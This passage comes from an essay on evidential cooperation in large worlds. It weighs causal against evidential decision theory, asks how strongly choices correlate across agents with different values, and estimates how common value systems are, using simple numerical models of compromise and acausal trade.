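Oesterheld has two replies. In the gum case a gene influences the choice, while in Hofstadter's game the choices match because the players reason alike, and some decision theories take only the second kind of connection into account. He also doubts that the choice in the gum case would still be evidence about the gene after someone reflected on it. The gene presumably works by making people crave gum. If you decide by thinking about both studies, your decision doesn't come from a craving, so it is little evidence about your genes.

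Causal decision theory also seems to give bad advice in some cases. In one from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, you must take one of two bets, both on the same proposition, which is that the world's past has already determined that you will choose the second bet. The first bet wins $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. You can't change the past, and the first bet is better whatever the past was like, so causal decision theory seems to recommend it. But if you take the first bet, the proposition is false and you lose $1, and if you take the second, it is true and you win $1. Some philosophers question whether this is a real decision at all, but anyone who accepts that it is has a strong reason to take the second bet.

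A causal decision theorist can cooperate with her copies if she plans ahead. If she learns that someone will copy her tonight and make the copies play Hofstadter's game tomorrow, she should commit to cooperating before she is copied, because this will cause all the copies to cooperate. But she can't do this with distant agents who already exist, because nothing she does now can influence them. To cooperate with them, she needs to give some credence to a decision theory in which her choice matters as evidence about theirs.

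An agent might not need a high credence in evidential decision theory to have reason to compromise. If causal decision theory is correct, she gives something up on her own world by compromising. If it is mistaken, she stands to gain on a vast number of worlds. So if she weighs the two theories as she would weigh rival moral theories, compromise is favoured even if she thinks causal decision theory is somewhat more likely to be right. Philosophers call this argument the evidentialist's wager. It has the same difficulties as the rule for moral uncertainty, since she needs a common scale for what is at stake on each theory. It is also much less persuasive if she is 99.99% sure of causal decision theory, because she would be basing her choices on a view she finds almost absurd, just because the gains would be so large if it were true.

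### Correlated with whom?

DiGiovanni's doubt that the choices of agents with different values are correlated is a bigger problem, because it could leave even an agent who rejects causal decision theory unable to act on ECL. The suffering reducer's choice might mostly be evidence about what other suffering reducers choose, and she has no need to trade with them.

The ten value systems can be used to calculate when compromise stops being worthwhile because a civilization's choice is correlated more strongly with the choices of those that share its values than with the choices of others. Suppose a billion civilizations hold each value system, instead of one. When a civilization compromises, others become more likely to do so too. It loses 7 for each civilization with the same values that switches to compromise, and gains 2 for each one with different values. There are nine times as many civilizations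 with different values. If the choice raises the probability of compromise by s for those with the same values and by d for those with different values, compromise is worthwhile when 9 × 2 × d is greater than 7 × s, so d must be at least about 39% of s. The conclusion is the same if s and d are both tiny, and in a large enough universe only their ratio matters.

In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, Buhler (2023) argues in detail that s is much larger than d. He observes that when two animals look and behave exactly alike, it is usually because they share an ancestor, and only occasionally because evolution produced the same result twice. Similarly, he expects agents whose decisions match to mostly share genes, experiences or a mental architecture, which also shape what agents value. He considers DiGiovanni's case the better statement of the same idea and warns that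 he may no longer agree with everything he wrote.

Oesterheld anticipated the worry that our decisions are correlated only with those of near-copies of ourselves. He doubts this because very different minds can use the same decision theory, and an agent who treats her choices as evidence can have any values. Buhler replies that a shared decision theory isn't enough. The two agents must also process information in compatible ways and have seen compatible evidence, or they won't reach the same view about whether their decisions are connected. He imagines Alice, whose judgement varies with her mood and with who is talking to her. Most of us would bet that her decision after lunch is more likely to match her own decision before lunch than that of a random superrational agent from another galaxy.

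I would be surprised if anyone bet otherwise, but Alice's decision depends on the average shift among everyone who shares her values, and the bet compares only one near-copy with one stranger. If her values are at all common in the universe, most of the agents who hold them are strangers. Suppose Alice's choice fully determines what her near-copies do, and shifts the probability that any stranger does the same by one percentage point, whatever the stranger's values. If near-copies make up 1% of the agents who share her values, the average shift among those agents is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1, or about 2 points. The shift among agents with different values is half of that, and Alice should compromise. If near-copies make up 2%, the average is about 3 points, the ratio falls to a third, and Alice should pursue her own values.

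 Nobody knows the real percentage, and such a small change in it reverses the answer.

Correlation could also be negative, so that Alice's cooperation made others less likely to cooperate. Oesterheld shows that this can't be true of agents in general. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always make the same choice. Among n agents who either cooperate or defect, the average covariance between pairs (a measure of how far their choices move together) can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)). For 101 agents the lower limit is −1/400, and it approaches zero as the number of agents grows.

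Defenders of ECL can try to raise d by describing the decision more abstractly. An art lover and a suffering reducer have different opportunities, but both can ask whether to commit to serving a compromise among everyone who makes the same commitment. At that level their situations look alike, and their values hardly enter into the reasoning. But the commitment is difficult to keep, because when the suffering reducer gets an opportunity to make art, she has to decide again, now knowing what she would give up. Her decision may be evidence only about agents facing much the same concrete choice, unless she can bind herself in some way that humans seem unable to.

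In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden allows for participants to have unequal influence over one another. He looks for a joint policy that every participant expects to gain from following, given how much each believes her own choice raises the probability that the others will do their part. Agents who think they have little influence over the rest would need better terms to join. To find such a policy, though, a participant would have to estimate how much influence distant strangers think they have over her.

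Even if some of the agents correlated with Alice have different values, Buhler doubts that they are a fair sample of all superrational agents. They came to reason as she does through some narrow set of circumstances, which probably also affected their values. A survey of every cooperator in the universe could therefore mislead her about the ones correlated with her. He concludes that she can probably best serve the compromise by continuing to pursue her own values, since she knows so little about what her partners value or how common each value is among them.

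## Should value systems of unknown prevalence be left out?

Buhler advises Alice to keep to her own values partly because she doesn't know how common any others are. Someone could accept the whole case for cooperating with distant agents and still give this reason for carrying on as before:

1. An agent can never be confident how common any value system other than her own is among the agents who might cooperate with her.
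2. She should not act for the sake of a value system unless she is confident that enough of those agents hold it.
3. So she should act only on her own values.

She almost certainly lacks this confidence, and requiring it seems like ordinary caution. For example, a donor who can give to a nearby hospital would need a good reason to give instead to one that may not exist.

But as Oesterheld points out, the suffering reducer doesn't know how common her own values are either. She knows that she cares about suffering, but not whether one in ten distant agents agrees with her or one in a million. If this ignorance were enough to exclude a value system from the compromise, hers would be excluded too, and no value systems would be left in it.

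How much weight a value system should have in a compromise depends partly on how many agents share it, so being sure of a goal doesn't show that it should have a large weight. Someone who wants to reduce suffering could ignore how common that goal is if she had no reason to cooperate. But she joined the compromise because she expects less suffering across the universe if everyone follows it than if everyone goes their own way.

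Leaving a value system out is also a guess about how common it is, since it has the same effect as being certain that nobody holds it. Suppose she thinks art lovers are equally likely to make up 20% of the relevant agents or none of them, so their expected share is 10%. That figure already includes her doubt about whether they exist, and cutting it to zero would count the same doubt twice. If weights are proportional to expected shares, the stakes in her original choice favour her own aim only if she expects suffering reducers to be more than a hundred times as common as art lovers, and not knowing how common they are gives her no reason to expect that.

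*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of replies to common objections, makes a similar point about the worry that our choices might correlate with strange and harmful choices elsewhere. Any such correlation exists whether or not we think about it, so an agent who ignores distant strangers still faces the risk.

Oesterheld concedes that the objection could succeed in some circumstances. If you had grown up on a planet where everyone shared your values, you might believe that other value systems existed elsewhere in the universe, but you would be justified in giving little weight to any specific one. On Earth, people care about very different things, and whatever your values are, some others are probably about as common here. You don't know whether those others are common elsewhere, but you don't know that about your own values either, unless the fact that you hold them is evidence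 that they are common.

Someone on the uniform planet could have two reasons for ignoring other value systems. She may think everyone everywhere is like her neighbours, in which case there is hardly anyone to compromise with. Or she may suspect that her planet is unusual but have no idea what anyone else wants, so even if her values are extremely rare, she has no better alternative to serving them. Both reasons are weaker for people on Earth, who have less cause to expect universal agreement and can see examples of what else an intelligent creature might care about.

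### How common is too common?

The example of the ten civilizations can be used to work out how common your own values must be before compromise stops being worthwhile. Each civilization could score 10 by its own values and 1 by everyone else's, or it could compromise and score 3 by everyone's. Now let q be the share of civilizations that have your values, and suppose that all of them decide alike. If they all pursue their own values, the average score per world by your values is:

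10 × q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 9q

If they all compromise, the average is 3. Compromise is better for you when 1 + 9q is less than 3, so when q is below 2/9, or about 22%. In the original example, q was 10%, and the average was 1.9 without compromise and 3 with it.

If you don't know q, you need to average over its possible values. Because 1 + 9q is a straight line, the result depends only on the share you expect, however unsure of it you are:

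| What you believe about q | All pursue their own values | All compromise |
|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 0.15 | 1 + 9 × 0.15 = 2.35 | 3 |
| It is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.3 | Between 1 and 3.7, with an average of 2.35 | 3 |

Someone who holds the second belief thinks there is about a 26% chance that q is above 2/9, in which case compromise will leave her worse off. She should still compromise, because she would lose at most 0.7 per world and could gain as much as 2. Her uncertainty may be a reason to look for more evidence before she acts, but it isn't a reason to choose her own values over the compromise.

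The same arithmetic can favour pursuing one's own values. Suppose an inhabitant of the uniform planet thinks there is a 15% chance that every civilization shares her values and an 85% chance that only one in ten does. Her expected q is 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.235, which is just above 2/9, so she should pursue her own values even though she thinks they are probably uncommon.

In these calculations, the compromise scores 3 by your values no matter how common those values are. If the civilizations instead made the compromise favour the most common values, its score would also depend on q, and the threshold would change.

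They also treat every civilization as equally likely to follow your lead. If some are more likely to than others, q has to be the share of civilizations with your values among those that would switch to compromise because you did. With ten equally common value systems, compromise was worthwhile if your choice shifted civilizations with different values at least 39% as much as those with your own. At that threshold, civilizations with your values make up 2/9 of those that switch, so this is the same threshold for q. If DiGiovanni is right about correlation, the relevant q could be close to 1 in a universe full of art lovers. But that would be a positive reason to think q is high, not a reason to leave out value systems because we can't tell how common they are.

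Buhler combines the two kinds of reason. In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, he argues that Alice should keep to her own values unless she can find out what her partners value, in what proportions, and which actions would serve the compromise better than pursuing her own values would. He thinks that if she tries to compromise without knowing this, she is more likely to be a "sucker" than to gain from the trade. She could try to simulate how her partners came to hold their values, but a useful simulation would have to track the effects of tiny accidents, and he doesn't expect it to be worth doing.

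On proportions, Buhler's starting point needs as much defence as any other, because it is correct only if the relevant q is high. He makes a stronger point when he asks whether Alice knows what her partners want.

### When a census wouldn't help

Suppose the ten civilizations know that their value systems are equally common but are bad at working out what the others want. A civilization that compromises still scores 3 by its own values. By yours it scores 3 if it has understood you, which happens with probability r, and otherwise 1, as if it hadn't tried. If everyone compromises, the average score by your values is:

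0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (1 + 2r) = 1.2 + 1.8r

This is more than the 1.9 you would get without compromise only if r is above 0.39, so the civilizations must understand one another about two times in five. If a failed attempt did harm and scored −1, they would have to succeed about 69% of the time. At present we might well fall short of either figure. Oesterheld admits that he can't tell whether the compromise favours or opposes, for example, the death penalty or mass surveillance.

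He suggests that we can still act without knowing what others value. We could study the question, or make it more likely that better-informed successors, including future AI systems, will cooperate. This is sensible if those successors eventually learn what distant agents want, but it only postpones the failure if nobody ever does.

An agent may also know what everyone wants but find it too varied to serve. Suppose 10% of agents share your values and the other 90% are divided equally among 900 value systems, with 0.1% each. To match serving your own values, an act that serves only one of those systems has to do a hundred times as much good by its standards as you could do by yours. There might always be some value system with stakes vast enough to meet this demand, which is a problem for this way of weighing them. An act that serves 300 of the systems at once, and does half as much good by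 the standards of each as you could do by yours, has a total of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, compared with 0.1 for serving your own.

Oesterheld argues that the compromise directs resources to shared concerns, such as welfare and justice, rather than to concerns that few agents share, such as loyalty to a particular tribe. This is because one act can rarely serve many tribal loyalties at once, not because the compromise gives the less common concerns less weight in total. He notes that someone who cares only about her own tribe would lose by this.

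In his commentary for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Lukas Gloor argues that including more value systems doesn't always improve a compromise, because attention is also limited. Working out how best to help three hundred value systems takes much longer than working it out for three, and partners who think about three hundred have less time for yours. He proposes including only value systems that we can observe on Earth. An agent would weight each one by how many people seriously interested in this kind of cooperation hold it and how influential they are, then even out the weights to allow for historical accidents. For a system she doesn't know, she could use a lottery to decide whether to study it, which would favor more common systems but still give rare ones some attention.

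Agents who follow Gloor's advice leave out nearly every value system in the universe because they can serve familiar ones better and can expect distant civilizations to serve the value systems that are familiar there. They would have the same reason if they knew exactly how common every value system was.

Value systems can also cancel each other out. Oesterheld observes that Marxism, Islam and the United States each have many admirers and many opponents, so it isn't clear whether the compromise favours any of them. If 12% of agents want something and 11% want the opposite just as strongly, together they have the same effect as a single group of 1%. However many agents care, if you can't tell which side is larger, you have no reason to expect the compromise to favour one over the other.

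In one of Oesterheld's examples, a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples rule separate universes, each with a hundred tons of steel. They know each other's aims perfectly, and each value system is held by exactly half the rulers. They still have nothing to gain from a compromise, because every ton the queen turns into staples is a ton lost to paperclips. If making more of a product makes each ruler more efficient at it, both do better when each makes only the product they want.

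A value system can be extremely common but impossible to help. Oesterheld imagines an intelligent species, the Namuhs, who care only about other Namuhs and whose bodies couldn't exist under our laws of physics. We could learn that they outnumber everyone else and are keen on superrationality, yet still find nothing we could do for them.

### One religion or a thousand?

If there is no evidence about how common different value systems are, assuming that they are all equally common gives results that depend on how you list them. This assumption applies what the economist John Maynard Keynes called the principle of indifference, which says that you should give two possibilities the same probability if you know of no reason to favour one over the other. The University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 0628 Paradox* illustrates the problem with colours. Something of unknown colour is either red or not red,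 so the principle gives red a probability of 1/2. By the same reasoning, black and blue each have a probability of 1/2. These probabilities add up to 3/2, but the total can't exceed 1 because the thing can't be more than one of these colours.

The suffering reducer has the same problem when she estimates q. She might list three value systems, namely reducing suffering, promoting art and science, and religion. If she expects them to be equally common, her q is 1/3, which is above 2/9, so in the ten civilizations' situation she should pursue her own values. Then she remembers that religions disagree and lists a thousand of them separately. Her value system is now one of 1,002, so her q is about 0.001 and she should compromise. Still without learning anything about the universe, she could bring q back up to about 1/3 by dividing suffering reducers into 500 groups according to how much they care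 about insects.

We may not be able to fix this by dividing the possibilities as finely as possible and treating the smallest ones as equally probable, because value systems can differ by degrees and so may have no finest division. Suppose some agents care about both suffering and paintings, and each thinks that some number of paintings, from 1 to 100, makes up for one unit of suffering. If you treat all numbers in this range as equally likely, you expect half the agents to require more than 50.5 paintings. But you could also describe the same agents by how much suffering one painting makes up for, which ranges from 0.01 to 1 unit. If you treat all those amounts as equally likely, you expect half the agents to require fewer than two paintings.

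The reply to the objection works even without indifference between all possible value systems. Suppose the suffering reducer can name four rival value systems and expects each to be at least as common as her own. The five shares add up to at most 1, so her expected q is at most 1/5, which is below 2/9. She doesn't need to know how many other value systems there are or how to count them.

She needs some basis for her expectation about the four rivals, such as their following on Earth. Splitting religion into four parts doesn't give her one, because she has to expect each part to be smaller than the whole, whatever she believes about religion overall. If she has no view about whether the rivals are as common as her own value system, she has no expected q and has to decide whether to use a number at all.

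Once she has estimates of this kind, how she counts value systems matters less. If half of all agents are religious and every religious agent would welcome a certain act, the act serves half of all agents, whether she counts their values as one system or a thousand.

### Near misses

If human values are fragile, as Yudkowsky holds, even a good guess about what distant agents want might be worthless to them. Oesterheld replies that Yudkowsky was concerned with the harder problem of giving an AI the values of one particular species. A superrational agent only has to benefit many cooperators and doesn't need to know which ones. If her guess about one agent's values is slightly wrong, it might still match another's.

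An attempt to serve a value system that narrowly misses it may still benefit someone, depending on how value systems are distributed. Oesterheld draws two imaginary maps on which similar value systems lie close together. On one, the values that agents hold form small clusters with a lot of empty space between them, so a near miss serves values that nobody holds. On the other, they fill a compact region, so a near miss serves slightly different agents from the ones intended.

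We can compare the maps using a line 100 units long. Suppose an act benefits every agent whose values lie within 1 unit of the point it is aimed at. In one universe, agents form ten clusters, 10 units apart, each with 10% of the population. In the other, they are spread evenly along the line. The table shows what percentage of agents an act benefits on average, ignoring the ends of the line:

| How agents aim | Ten clusters | Even spread |
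|---|---|---|
| At random | 2% (a 20% chance of benefiting 10%) | 2% |
| At a cluster, missing by anything up to 2 units either way | 5% (a 50% chance of benefiting 10%) | 2% |
| At a cluster, but always 2 units too low | 0% | 2% |

A blind guess does equally well in both universes, because in the clustered one it benefits five times as many agents a fifth as often. A moderately accurate guess does better in the clustered one. The empty space is a serious problem only when everyone makes the same mistake, such as forgetting about boredom. This could well happen under ECL, since agents who think alike probably overlook the same things.

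On either map, it helps to know roughly where the agents are. If they were all in one fifth of the line, and everyone knew which fifth, a random guess within it would benefit 10% of them on average.

Oesterheld suspects that value systems on Earth form clusters, but that many of the gaps between them are accidental. Many people follow most of the Bible's moral teaching and many follow most of the Quran's, while few follow a mixture. If history had gone slightly differently, the Bible might have included a rule to fast during Ramadan. In a large enough universe, he expects such variations to exist and to be about as common as the two religions we know. This is plausible for rules about fasting, which could easily have been different, but less so for something like boredom. If evolution gives nearly every intelligent species a dislike of endless repetition, hardly anyone anywhere will want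 a world that repeats itself forever.

For the time being, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* recommends acts that are likely to benefit a broad range of agents at little cost to one's own values. On the line, such an act might benefit everyone within 5 units of its target. That would be 10% of agents in either universe, even if everyone aimed 2 units too low. The act could help each of them a fifth as much as a narrower act aimed at random would help each agent it reached, and still do as much good overall.

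## What do an agent's own values tell it about how common they are?

If you draw one chip from an urn of unknown contents and it is blue, you should expect more of the remaining chips to be blue than you did before. An agent who has never met anyone else can reason the same way from her own values. She has observed one member of the population, herself, and she is more likely to have common values than rare ones. She can therefore expect her value system to be more common than any other, without assuming that it is correct or deserves special treatment.

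Krueger and Clement's *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (1994) uses the urn to discuss a finding in psychology. In 1931 Katz and Allport noticed that the more students admitted to cheating on an exam, the more cheating they expected from others. More than a hundred later studies found that people tend to think their own characteristics are common. Psychologists regarded this as irrational until Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that people are right to generalize from themselves to some extent. For example, if 70% of film-goers like an actor and every film-goer assumes that most others share her opinion, 70% of them are right.

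The same research suggests that people treat their own answers as stronger evidence of what others think than they are. Krueger and Clement asked 122 students whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, and what percentage of adults would agree. For every statement, the students who agreed with it gave a higher average estimate than those who didn't. Their estimates still erred towards their own answers when the researchers warned them about the bias, showed them the true percentage after each estimate, or did both. In another experiment, the bias persisted even when people learned that 20 randomly chosen others had all given the same answer.

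Suppose you start out thinking that every percentage of agreement with a statement is equally likely. If your own answer is all you have to go on, you should expect 67% of people to agree with the statement if you do, and 33% if you don't. Once you learn that 20 other people all agree with it, those estimates should rise to 96% and 91%, so your own answer should then make little difference. An agent who feels sure that her values must be widespread is therefore probably giving one observation too much weight.

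### Ten possible value systems

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how much one observation could be worth. Suppose there are K possible value systems. Before the agent considers her own values, she has no reason to expect any system to be more common than another, but she doesn't know how the population divides among them. A symmetric Dirichlet distribution can represent this uncertainty. It assigns probabilities to all the ways of dividing a population into K shares, and it has one parameter, a, which is larger the more equal she expects the shares to be. The calculation works as if she had already seen a holders of each system, where a can be a fraction. Once she counts herself as one more observation, the expected share of her own system is:

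(1 + a) / (1 + K × a)

With ten possible systems, each had an expected share of 0.1 before she looked at her own values. The table shows what happens afterwards.

| a | What she expected beforehand | Expected share of her own system | Expected share of each other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nearly equal shares | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | Every division equally likely | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | Rather unequal shares | 0.25 | 0.08 |
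| 0.1 | One or two dominant systems | 0.55 | 0.05 |

In the example of the ten civilizations, compromise stopped being worthwhile when an agent's expected share for her own values rose above 2/9, or about 0.22. She should therefore compromise if a is 1 and pursue her own values if a is 0.5. Few people would have a firm opinion about which number is better. The formula also gives the probability that two agents picked at random share a value system, which may help. Someone who chooses 0.5 over 1 thinks that two strangers would agree 25% of the time rather than 18%, but it is hard to see how anyone could know that about the universe.

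The model is consistent with Oesterheld's view that an agent's own values have no privileged position a priori, because all ten value systems start out equal. The agent raises her estimate for her own system only because she has observed someone who holds it, and an art lover who reasons the same way should raise her estimate for art by the same amount.

The model also helps with the problem of how to count value systems. If the agent lists a thousand systems instead of ten and keeps a at 0.5, her own expected share falls from 0.25 to 0.003. But when she splits a system into parts, she should also divide its a among them. If she splits each of the other nine systems into a hundred parts and gives each part an a of 0.005, her own expected share stays at 0.25. She still has to decide how large the total of the a values should be, because no way of listing the systems determines it.

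### Nine neighbours

If she then meets nine other people and one of them shares her values, she has observed ten agents, two of whom hold her value system. Her own values are now a tenth of her evidence. With a at 0.5, the expected share of her value system is (2 + 0.5) / (10 + 5), or 0.17, so she should now compromise. With a at 1, the share is 0.15, so her choice no longer depends on which of the two numbers she picked.

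This calculation wrongly treats the nine neighbours as independent draws from the universe. If all nine had agreed with her, it would have put her system's share at 0.70. But if everyone on her planet learned their values from the same source, she and her neighbours count as only one observation, and the estimate is still 0.25.

Disagreement is more informative, because it requires at least two sources. Suppose that the neighbour who agrees with her had the same teacher, and that the other eight all follow a single prophet. She then has two independent observations, one of which is her own, and her expected share is (1 + 0.5) / (2 + 5), or 0.21. This is just below 2/9, so one independent disagreement is enough to change her decision. If she had started with a at 0.1, it would not be enough. Her expected share would be 0.37 with two independent observations but 0.19 with ten, so she would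 need to know how her neighbours came by their views.

People who never influenced one another may still have inherited many of the same values because they belong to one species. Oesterheld warns that the few people on Earth who accept superrationality may be unrepresentative because of accidents of history. He also says that only a small fraction of superrational agents may resemble humans, since most could be artificial intelligences or computer emulations of brains. In that case, even a perfect survey of humanity would mainly show how common different values are among the human part of the population.

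Neighbours are still useful because they provide specific alternatives. Suppose there are far too many possible value systems to list, and the agent spreads a total prior weight of 5 thinly over all of them, with each observation adding 1. After observing only herself, she expects her own system to have a share of 1/6. The others share the remaining 5/6, but each has an expected share of practically zero, so she has no particular alternative to serve. This is much like Oesterheld's planet where everyone has the same values. If she then meets one person who independently came to value something else, both systems have an expected share of 1/7, and she has no more reason to think her own is widespread than her neighbour's.

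### Is she a random draw?

One might object that having certain values is not like drawing a chip from an urn. Someone who draws a blue chip could have drawn a red one, but it isn't clear that an agent could have been somebody else. If she couldn't, it seems odd to call her values a random sample.

But the argument holds even if nobody picked the agent. Suppose that 90% of agents hold one value system and 10% hold another, and nobody knows which is the common one. If every agent bets that her own is the common one, 90% win. An agent who knows nothing that sets her apart from the rest has no reason to expect to be among the losers. If she does know of a difference, such as having grown up in an isolated sect, she should take it into account, just as you would if you knew someone had put the blue chips on top.

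It is harder to say which population she is drawn from. For cooperation, she wants to know how common her values are among agents whose decisions correlate with hers. She belongs to that population, whereas most of her neighbours have probably never considered superrationality and might reject it if they did, so her own values could be better evidence than a neighbour's. Oesterheld looks at people in general because so few are superrational, and assumes that superrational people's values resemble those of the civilization they come from. If that is wrong, the nine neighbours count for less and her estimate moves back towards 0.25.

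Other superrational people would be a better sample if they had come to superrationality independently. But if the idea spread through a circle of friends who already cared about suffering, their agreement about values would reflect who told whom, and the agent might be in the circle only because she shared those values.

### What each type believes about the others

Treutlein builds this kind of evidence into his model of cooperation. All agents begin with the same probability distribution over everyone's types, meaning their values and circumstances. Each agent then updates on her own type to get p(t′ | t), her belief about how common each type is among the others.

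If agents' types are independent, an agent who learns her own type learns nothing about anyone else's. In one of Treutlein's examples, all agents, whatever their type, believe that three quarters of agents belong to one type and one quarter to the other. Both types can still gain from trade. Under the bargaining rule he uses, the common type ends up about 23% better off than without a compromise, and the rare type more than 50% better off.

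It is different when agents consider their own type more likely than others do. An agent of type t gains from a compromise only if the following is true:

the sum, over all other types t′, of p(t′ | t) × what t gains when an agent of type t′ compromises > p(t | t) × what t loses when an agent of type t compromises

This again gives the threshold of 2/9 for the ten civilizations. Treutlein argues that the same probabilities can include doubts about whether other agents reason similarly.

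### The double decrease

As agents become more confident that others share their type, the gains from trade can shrink quickly. Treutlein considers two symmetric types, where each agent divides her resources between her own values and the other type's. In the first version, the good that resources do rises with their square root, so four times the resources do twice as much good.

Let p be the probability that another agent shares your type, and let y be the fraction of resources that everyone gives to the other type. In a large population, what you can expect from each of the others is proportional to:

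p × √(1 − y) + (1 − p) × √y

The first part comes from agents of your own type and the second from the others. The best choice of y is (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²). Everyone gives away half if p is 0.5, 10% if it is 0.75, and 1.2% if it is 0.9.

| Probability that another agent shares your type | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 5% | 30% |
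| 0.9 | 0.6% | 9% |

The gains are relative to what an agent would expect if everyone served only their own values. With square-root returns, they nearly vanish even when there is a one-in-ten chance that another agent is of the other type. Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, first observed this effect and called it a "double decrease". When you think potential partners are rarer, you expect help from fewer of them. They also think agents like you are rarer, so each of them gives you less. When the other type is rare, halving its probability cuts the gain to about a quarter. Armstrong adds that anything else that makes a deal harder to reach will shrink the network of traders further.

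An agent's own values could be enough to bring this about. In the Dirichlet model with two possible systems, an agent who counts herself as one observation gets a p of 0.75 if a is 0.5, and 0.9 if a is 0.125. In the first case, the gain falls from 41% to 5% because every agent has made that one observation.

The last column of the table is for logarithmic returns, where each doubling of resources adds the same amount of good, and each agent has a billion units to spend. The best policy is now to give the other type a fraction equal to its probability, so agents who think it has a one-in-ten chance give it a tenth of their resources. Because returns diminish so steeply, an agent who gives away a tenth of her billion units does only about 0.5% less good for her own values, and she does 89% as much good for the other type as if she had given it everything. With square-root returns, the same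 gift would mean 5% less good for her own values and only 32% as much good for the other type as giving it everything.

If agents could serve both types in full without any trade-off, the gain would be (1 − p)/p, or 100%, 33% and 11% for the three probabilities in the table. Logarithmic returns come close to this. Partners still become rarer as p rises, but each one still gives nearly all the help it could, so the gain falls almost entirely because there are fewer partners. The gains are smaller with fewer resources, at about 70%, 17% and 3% with 100 units instead of a billion.

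At the other extreme, if each unit of resources does as much good as the last and both types are equally easy to help, there is nothing to gain from trade. An agent who thinks that most others share her values would then do better if everyone pursued only their own values. The suffering reducer is at the end of the range that favours compromise, because so little suffering is left around her that further effort achieves almost nothing. If she lived among millions of suffering animals that she could easily help, even a modest belief that others share her values could leave her with no reason to compromise.

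### Agreeing before you know

In the example of the two mirror-image types, an agent would not avoid these losses by settling on a compromise before she considers her own values. Even without knowing her type, she would know that any two agents have a 90% chance of sharing one, so she would already expect little from trade. Treutlein notes that people disagree about whether agents should update on their own type at all, though in his model they do.

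Committing early can help when the agents will learn something that favours one of them. In Oesterheld's example, two people will each get a pair of buttons for a distant cake machine. One button sends some cake to whoever presses it, and the other sends 20% more cake to the other person. The first person likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, the second has the opposite preference, and neither knows yet which kind the machine makes. They agree to maximize the sum of their utilities, so all the cake will go to whoever likes that kind more.

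Suppose the smaller amount of cake is one unit, worth 2 to someone who prefers that flavour and 1 to someone who doesn't. If both flavours are equally likely, each person can expect 2.2 from the agreement, compared with 1.5 if both keep their own cake. Then they learn that the machine makes vanilla. The first person will get nothing under the agreement, so she would like to back out. Oesterheld thinks both should commit beforehand to ignore what they learn. He doubts that the weights in a compromise across the universe would shift much in practice, because an agent would need broad and reliable knowledge of distant places to find out that the compromise disadvantaged it.

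### A common starting point

In Treutlein's model, all agents start from the same prior and know that the others do too. He considers this assumption unrealistic and is unsure whether dropping it would only reduce the gains from cooperation or make the whole analysis fail.

A variation on his square-root example shows how it could fail. Suppose you think others have a 75% chance of sharing your type, while agents of the other type think others have a 90% chance of sharing theirs. Each side gives what would be best if the other agreed with its estimate, so you give away 10% of your resources and they give away 1.2% of theirs. By your own estimate, you end up about 1.5% worse off than if nobody had traded. To avoid this, you would have to know both how common distant strangers' values are and how common those strangers think they are.

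Treutlein also assumes a finite number of types and many more agents than types. If nearly every agent had her own type, a larger universe would contain more types but no more agents of any given type. What an agent does for her own values on her own world would then no longer be negligible compared with the help she could expect from any particular type. Treutlein leaves open whether value systems fall into a few clusters or are about as numerous as agents.

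## What evidence is there about which values are widespread?

Nearly all the evidence about which values are widespread comes from one species, and its worth depends on which population an agent is asking about. In the survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, the 2009 PhilPapers survey, the 23.6% who chose consequentialism compare with 44.1% who chose deontology or virtue ethics (which puts good character first) and 32.3% who answered "other". The same 23.6% is good evidence about some populations and nearly worthless for others:

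| Population | What the 23.6% is worth |
|---|---|
| Living humans | Little, because philosophers are few and unusual |
| Humans who have reflected on ethics | Quite a lot, if philosophers got their views from reflection and didn't enter the profession with them |
| All evolved agents | It shows that at least one species produces consequentialists |
| Agents who cooperate superrationally | It depends on whether consequentialists accept superrationality more often than other people do |

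A compromise depends on the values of the last of these populations, which nobody can survey. Suppose a consequentialist ignores this and assumes that 23.6% of agents share her values. That is just above the threshold of 2/9 in the example of the ten civilizations, so she would pursue her own aims. But consequentialists also disagree about which results are good. If only half of them agree with her, her share is about 12% and she should compromise.

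### What people tell researchers

People's labels for their views are a poor guide to what they want. In the same survey, 23.6% of philosophers called themselves consequentialists, but 68.2% would divert the runaway trolley and only 7.6% would not. At least 44.6% would therefore divert it without calling themselves consequentialists. Cooperating with distant agents requires only that someone cares somewhat about how things turn out, so far more philosophers than that 23.6% could take part. For example, someone who refuses to lie on principle may also want other people to lie less, and an agent in another galaxy could help bring that about.

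The moral foundations theory of Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph sorts moral concerns into five basic kinds: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Haidt and his colleagues found that liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while social conservatives draw on all five.

The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene objects that American conservatives respect only their own group's authorities. They have little regard for the United Nations and are pleased when Iranians protest against their government. A questionnaire about respect for authority could put American and Iranian conservatives in the same category, although each group would be dismayed if the other's authorities gained power. Fairness has a milder version of this problem, since a progressive may think large differences in wealth are unfair, while a libertarian may think redistributing wealth is unfair.

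Broader categories also make values look more common. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel use only two scales to describe moral differences between societies, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. Someone who wants to reduce suffering and someone who loves art might get the same scores on both. The scales are useful for comparing countries such as Sweden and Egypt, but they don't show how many agents share either person's specific values.

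An agent may need surveys even for the society she has lived in all her life, because she may misjudge how common its values are. *Mapping and Increasing Americans’ Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future* (Law, Gittle and colleagues, 2025) reports eight studies, with 6,464 participants, on Americans' support for policies and institutions that would protect future generations or represent them politically. Support was widespread in both parties, but people vastly underestimated how many others shared it.

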